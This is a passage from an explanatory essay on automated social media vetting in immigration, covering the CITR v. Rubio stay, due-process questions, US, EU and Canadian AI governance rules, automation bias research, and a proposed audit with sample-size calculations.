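Boasberg found that CITR had standing because the policy had damaged its own work. Members had refused to put their names to a report and had asked to be removed from the coalition's website. The coalition had suspended events in the United States and planned to split its annual summit in two so that nobody would have to cross a border, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The government argued that this was spending on advocacy, which cannot create standing. Boasberg answered that CITR was paying to keep existing activities going,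 not to campaign against the policy.

He then held that the limits on reviewing revocations and removals did not apply. CITR has no visa and cannot be deported, so it could never raise its claims in a deportation case. It also had not asked him to review any individual's visa or removal.

On the First Amendment, the judge found that the policy probably punished one side of a public debate, since a noncitizen who wanted platforms to remove fewer posts had no comparable reason to worry. The government promised that only people tied to foreign governments were at risk, but it had shown no such tie for the five researchers and nonprofit leaders it named. When pressed at the hearing, the government's lawyer said that he lacked the full records on the five and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by their cases.

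Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech. He therefore compared the policy's lawful and unlawful uses and found that the unlawful ones were probably substantial. He did not have to decide how much deference immigration policy deserves, because in his view calling protected research "censorship" did not make it even a facially legitimate reason to exclude someone. An appeals court might question this reasoning most closely, because *Mandel* and *Muñoz* leave judges little room to examine a stated reason and many of the H-1B applicants covered by the cable were abroad.

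His remedy was a stay under the Administrative Procedure Act, which suspends a policy without ordering officials to do anything. That difference mattered because § 1252(f)(1) limits injunctions. Three weeks earlier, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had held in an opinion by Judge Walker (2026) that the provision does not cover such stays. The stay also protects people outside CITR.

The stay lasts only while the case continues, and it rests on a finding that CITR will probably win. Boasberg did not decide whether the policy was too vague or review any individual refusal or deportation decision. He also declined to forbid the government from using information disclosed in the lawsuit for immigration enforcement, though CITR may ask again if a concrete threat appears. The law firm Fragomen notes in *Federal District Court Temporarily Stays State Department Policy on Visa Applicants*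 (2026) that the State Department's general online presence review continues. An officer can therefore still read an applicant's LinkedIn profile and refuse her on another ground, and she may have no way of knowing whether her work influenced the decision.

The two sides soon disagreed about what the stay covered. CITR asked for clarification in August, and the court granted part of its request on 1 October. On 4 November the court confirmed that the stay also covers a disputed "paragraph 8", according to the filings listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. Fragomen had expected the State Department to appeal, but the institute's list, which ends with the November order, includes no appeal.

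### Is an automated flag a due-process violation?

None of these rulings decides whether the government violates due process by relying on an automated flag. In the Stanford and Boston cases, the evidence concerned human analysts and a private website. In CITR's case, it concerned the criteria that officers had to apply. The unions' lawsuit in New York alleges automated surveillance, but its claims rest on the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act.

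Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges usually weigh how much a person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make mistakes that a better one would prevent, and how much the better one would burden the government. For a permanent resident facing deportation, the loss is severe, and showing her the flagged post and asking whether she wrote it would take little effort. The government could answer that the flag was only a lead, that an officer made the decision, and that revealing how the software works would help people evade it. The risk of evasion is a reason to withhold a score or a search term, but rarely a reason to withhold a public post.

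The claim would be much weaker for a student whose visa can be revoked at officials' discretion, because courts often find that people have no protected interest in a discretionary benefit. An applicant abroad would probably lose before a judge applied the test. Either would also have to learn that they had been flagged.

Ana could also rely on *Bridges*, in which the Supreme Court faulted officials for using evidence that their own rules excluded. If USCIS refused her over an account it had never shown her, she could argue that it had broken its disclosure rule and would not have to prove that the Constitution forbids automated flags. She would still have to overcome the limits on judicial review of discretionary decisions.

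The closest precedent on a mistaken flag comes from later in Ibrahim's case. In 2014, after eight years of litigation, a federal judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. He held that due process required the government to correct its records, but he did not order it to give her a visa, which the State Department had refused her again during the case.

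## What oversight would have to include

No court has yet decided what an agency owes a person its software has flagged, but a White House memorandum in the United States, the AI Act in the European Union and a directive in Canada now cover government AI in immigration. None deals specifically with social media vetting. To compare them, suppose an agency wants to run a classifier over the posts of visa applicants such as Ana and flag those who appear to support terrorism.

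### United States: a strict test with several exits

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning tools whose output is a principal basis for important decisions. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, and the classifier could fall under three of them: social media monitoring in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreigners seeking entry or residence, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

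An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can feed the tool test data and examine the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the likely effects on civil liberties. A colleague who did not work on the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, "when appropriate", offer affected people a human review and an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool.

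These duties would catch some of the faults in the early pilots. But they don't include publishing error rates, testing each language separately or telling Ana that software flagged her. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so she could not rely on it in court.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary. In December 2024, under an earlier version of the rules, DHS (2024) reported that it had needed no waivers for any tool in use.

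An agency can more easily avoid the requirements for "high-impact" AI by deciding that a tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision or action, which puts the tool outside the definition. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the tool only supported a decision. DHS made a similar argument under the earlier rules, when it classed some tools as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output, as Just Security reported.

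The memorandum also exempts small pilots, national security systems and software that only follows rules written by people. Fixed rules like those in ATLAS could therefore sort immigrants without any of these safeguards.

DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, months after the deadline, and filled in most of the missing safeguards. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found that ICE had relabelled a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year. Earlier inventories had larger gaps. Lawfare cites records showing that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

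DHS issued a directive on AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reports that it forbids staff to use AI output as the sole basis for enforcement or for denying a benefit. It also bans "unlawful or improper" large-scale monitoring and, according to CDO Magazine, profiling people in retaliation for exercising constitutional rights. The ban on retaliation is valuable because it limits what a tool may be used for, not just how well it must work. The "sole basis" rule is much weaker, since an officer who glances at the flagged post can claim a second basis.

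### European Union: broad coverage, postponed and out of public view

The EU's AI Act classifies a tool as high-risk based on its intended purpose, and one listed purpose is assessing the risk a person poses when entering or staying in a member state. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a personal score or flag is enough if it can influence a decision on entry or stay. Human review does not change the classification, so the argument DHS used for its 46 tools would fail under the Act.

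The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classifies a system as high-risk if an AI program finds patterns in past cases and ordinary software applies them as fixed rules to named travellers. High-risk status brings duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Commission's draft, ranking migrants over time on their behaviour, including online activity, to produce a general trustworthiness score may be prohibited "social scoring". A single flag for a single visa decision would probably be lawful but high-risk.

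Software that only translates interviews or summarises them neutrally can be exempt from the category's duties, although a bad translation can make harmless words look threatening. Trend analysis that does not identify individuals falls outside the category altogether, so a programme like EASO's monitoring of Tigrinya speakers might not be covered, even though the data protection supervisor was concerned about harm to whole groups.

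Public authorities must register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for migration systems go in a "secure non-public section" and require less information (European Union, 2024). A regulator could look up the classifier there, but Ana, her lawyer or a journalist could not.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, moving the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and support. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and older AI systems in the EU's large shared databases have until the end of that year, according to FPF's *EU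 AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### Canada: a published assessment that applicants could not use

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire that assigns each system an impact level from 1 to 4. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what this disclosure achieved for one system, which sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system uses a decision tree, a series of branching questions, and can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases. It does not screen social media. Officers make every refusal and see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis.

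The questionnaire put the system at level 2, for moderate and reversible effects. That level requires a peer review, quarterly checks, basic bias tests, a human override and a way to seek redress. A classifier that flagged people as possible supporters of terrorism would probably score higher. The government published the questionnaire and the National Research Council's peer review. The reviewers praised the decision tree as transparent but suggested trying more complex models. The immigration department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

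This is more than the public knows about any American vetting tool. But only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a written explanation, and the department did not publish many of the documents on its bias tests and data checks. The assessment gave few details about which facts the system used or what made an application "complex".

Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and studied the roughly 5 percent that clearly concerned visitor visas. Applicants were trying to work out the criteria from one another's results. They asked how much money to show, whether nationality mattered and whether an American visa would speed things up. One described a friend who reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and was refused in a letter citing insufficient funds.

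An officer refused that traveller, and the software may have played no part. Publishing the whole decision tree would not have told him how much money the officer expected. Reddit users are also not a representative sample. But the case shows that describing a system is a poor substitute for explaining a decision. A vetting agency could publish an excellent assessment of its classifier, and Ana could still have no way to learn which post had counted against her.

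Secrecy also makes the agency's work harder. Das and colleagues argue that applicants who have to guess at the criteria may tailor or misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify.

### Automation bias

All three regimes rely on a human to catch the software's mistakes, but people tend to give too much weight to a computer's advice. Psychologists call this automation bias.

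In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

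Those two results correspond to the two errors in vetting. An officer may overlook a threat because the software did not flag it, or uphold a mistaken flag even though the post itself is clearly harmless.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an automated system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

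Neither experiment involved immigration officers, and people do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that participants in Dutch experiments on personnel decisions were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. An officer may defer just as readily to an analyst's referral letter as to software, but software can produce far more referrals.

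An agency can reduce the score's influence on officers by having them read the post and its thread, and record a judgment, before they see the score. Officers who receive only flagged posts will still know that the software flagged them, so the agency should mix in some posts that the software did not flag. It should also plant false flags on posts that experts have already judged harmless. The share of these false flags that officers uphold would show how much protection human review provides.

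### A specification

Oversight would first have to require a written definition of what the vetting is meant to find, precise enough that two trained readers applying it separately would usually agree. An agency could define endorsement of terrorist activity by starting from the statute and adding examples. It would also have to list what does not count, such as quotation, satire and criticism of a government. A "hostile attitude" is too vague to define this way. The agency should publish the definition so that applicants know what reviewers are looking for.

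Before using the classifier, the agency would test it in every language and major dialect it will be used on. The test accounts should resemble those of real applicants, with very few true cases among them, and native speakers should label the posts. If nobody has tested the tool in Pashto, it should not run on Pashto posts. Agencies cannot assume that vendors have done this testing, since New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that only 16 percent of DHS AI uses developed by contractors had reported performance measures. The agency should publish precision and the false positive rate for each language before launch and every year afterwards.

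Each flag needs a log of the account, how the software matched it to the applicant, the original post, the translation, the software version, the score, and the officer's decision with reasons. Without that record, neither an auditor nor a judge can reconstruct what happened. But the logs would also be a collection of people's political opinions. New America cites a report that one CBP social media tool keeps personal information for 75 years. A better rule would be to delete each log once the case and any appeal are over, and keep only statistics that don't identify anyone.

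The officer who reads the post must know the language and have the authority to reject the flag. A rejection should end the matter and remove the flag from the file, so that the next officer does not treat it as a sign of trouble. The rules would also have to bar superiors from reviving a rejected flag without new evidence, to avoid a repeat of the Öztürk case.

If the officer upholds the flag, Ana should receive the post, the name of the account and the legal ground, and have perhaps 30 days to answer before the decision. If she shows that the flag was a mistake, the agency must correct its records and tell every other agency that received the flag.

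Someone outside the agency has to check all this. The independent reviewer in the American memorandum works for the agency, and USCIS's controls on social media use are internal too. USCIS describes these controls as privacy reviews, staff training and signed rules of behaviour. The Government Accountability Office could do the checking if it chose its own samples and published the results.

Finally, permission to use the tool should expire, perhaps after two years, unless the agency meets targets it set in advance. DHS's inspector general found in 2017 that the early pilots had no such targets. ICE used another tool, the "Hurricane Score", from February 2019 until 2026 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond. When FedScoop asked a researcher about the tool's retirement, the researcher could only guess that it had not helped much.

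### A worked audit

An auditor needs two samples, one of flagged people to measure precision and one of unflagged people to look for missed cases. The number of flags to check is

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the precision, and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. The auditor does not know p in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 3 percentage points, or 0.03, the formula gives about 1,070 flags. The total number of flags has little effect on the required sample size as long as it is much larger than the sample.

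In the earlier example, a tool screened 55 million people for 5,500 real cases, found 5,225 of them and wrongly flagged about 550,000 other people. A random sample of 1,070 flags would easily be large enough to show that nearly all the tool's flags are wrong, since only about 10 in the sample would be correct.

Missed cases are much harder to measure because they are so rare. Suppose the auditor checks 30,000 unflagged people and finds no missed case. If a share m of all unflagged people are missed cases, the chance of this result is

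(1 − m)^30,000

When m is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 5 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the tool missed at most about 1 in 10,000 of the people it did not flag.

Fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged people were missed cases, but the tool left about 54.4 million people unflagged, so it could still have missed about 5,400 cases. It found only 5,225, so the result is consistent both with a tool that caught everyone and with one that missed about half. An agency that reported only the 1 in 10,000 figure would be accurate but would conceal how large a share of cases the tool may have missed.

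The table uses the staffing cost of the 2016 refugee pilots, $48.70 per person checked.

| Sample | What the auditor could conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 flagged people | Overall precision, within 3 points | $52,000 |
| 1,070 flagged people in each of ten languages | Precision in each language, within 3 points | $520,000 |
| 30,000 unflagged people, no missed case | At most about 5,400 missed | $1.5 million |
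| 327,000 unflagged people, no missed case | At most about 500 missed | $16 million |

An auditor could save money by sampling more heavily from people who scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are probably most common, and weighting the results to correct for this. Planting test accounts that fit the definition would also show how many the tool catches, though invented accounts may be easier to spot than real ones. If the tool flags none of 3,000 harmless accounts in a language during tests before launch, its false positive rate in that language is probably below 1 in 1,000.

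All these figures depend on the auditor recognising a real case. Two readers should judge each account separately, without knowing whether the software flagged it. Suppose they agree that 40 of the 1,070 flags are correct, and only one of them accepts another 60. Precision is then 3.7 percent if both readers must accept a flag and 9.3 percent if one is enough, and the auditor should publish both figures. Readers cannot recognise a terrorist whose posts give no sign of it, so the audit measures whether the tool finds certain kinds of posts, not whether it finds dangerous people.

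### Secrecy, cost and lawful opinion

Agencies will object that disclosure helps people evade the software, and for some information they are right. If the government announced that its classifier missed half the threats in Moroccan Arabic, a recruiter would know which dialect to use. The auditor could keep the miss rates for each language confidential, along with search terms and cut-off scores. It could still publish precision, the share of flags that are correct, because learning that most flags are wrong does not help anyone avoid one. The EU's closed register shows that regulators can receive details withheld from the public, though it goes too far by hiding even the existence of a system.

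Cost is a weaker objection. Reading samples of flags in ten languages and of 30,000 unflagged people would cost about $2 million, or $4 million with two readers for each account, compared with $27 million for reading every flag. Notices would add to the cost, but the agency would send them only to people whose flags an officer had upheld, about 32,500 in the example. The main burden would be delay, since each of them might reply with evidence that an officer has to read. An agency that doesn't have time to read replies from the people it is about to refuse should flag fewer people.

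A more fundamental objection is that no audit can fix a tool built to detect a lawful opinion, because greater accuracy would only make the agency better at penalising lawful speech. UAW and the other unions allege in their complaint that the government searches for "disfavored viewpoints" to act against the people who hold them. A classifier that found criticism of American foreign policy with 99 percent precision could pass every test above. The definition would be clear, the logs would be complete, and Ana would receive a notice containing a post she really wrote.

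The objection is right about such a tool, and the agency should not build it. Before anyone measures how well software detects a category, someone therefore has to decide whether the government may act on that category at all. The answer depends partly on who is being screened. Courts give applicants abroad so little protection that Congress would have to set the limit in their cases.

The objection does not rule out every tool that classifies opinions. A tool that flagged only endorsements of terrorist activity would detect something the law already covers. It would still scare some people away from discussing terrorism, which is a reason to keep the definition narrow.

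A written definition also makes an unlawful target easier to challenge. If the definition were published, challengers would not have to rely on press reports, as the coalition of technology researchers did with the State Department's cable. USCIS would also have to choose between the narrow categories in section 313(a) and its broader language about people who "despise the country". A classifier built on the broader language should fail the legal review, so there would be no reason to test its accuracy.
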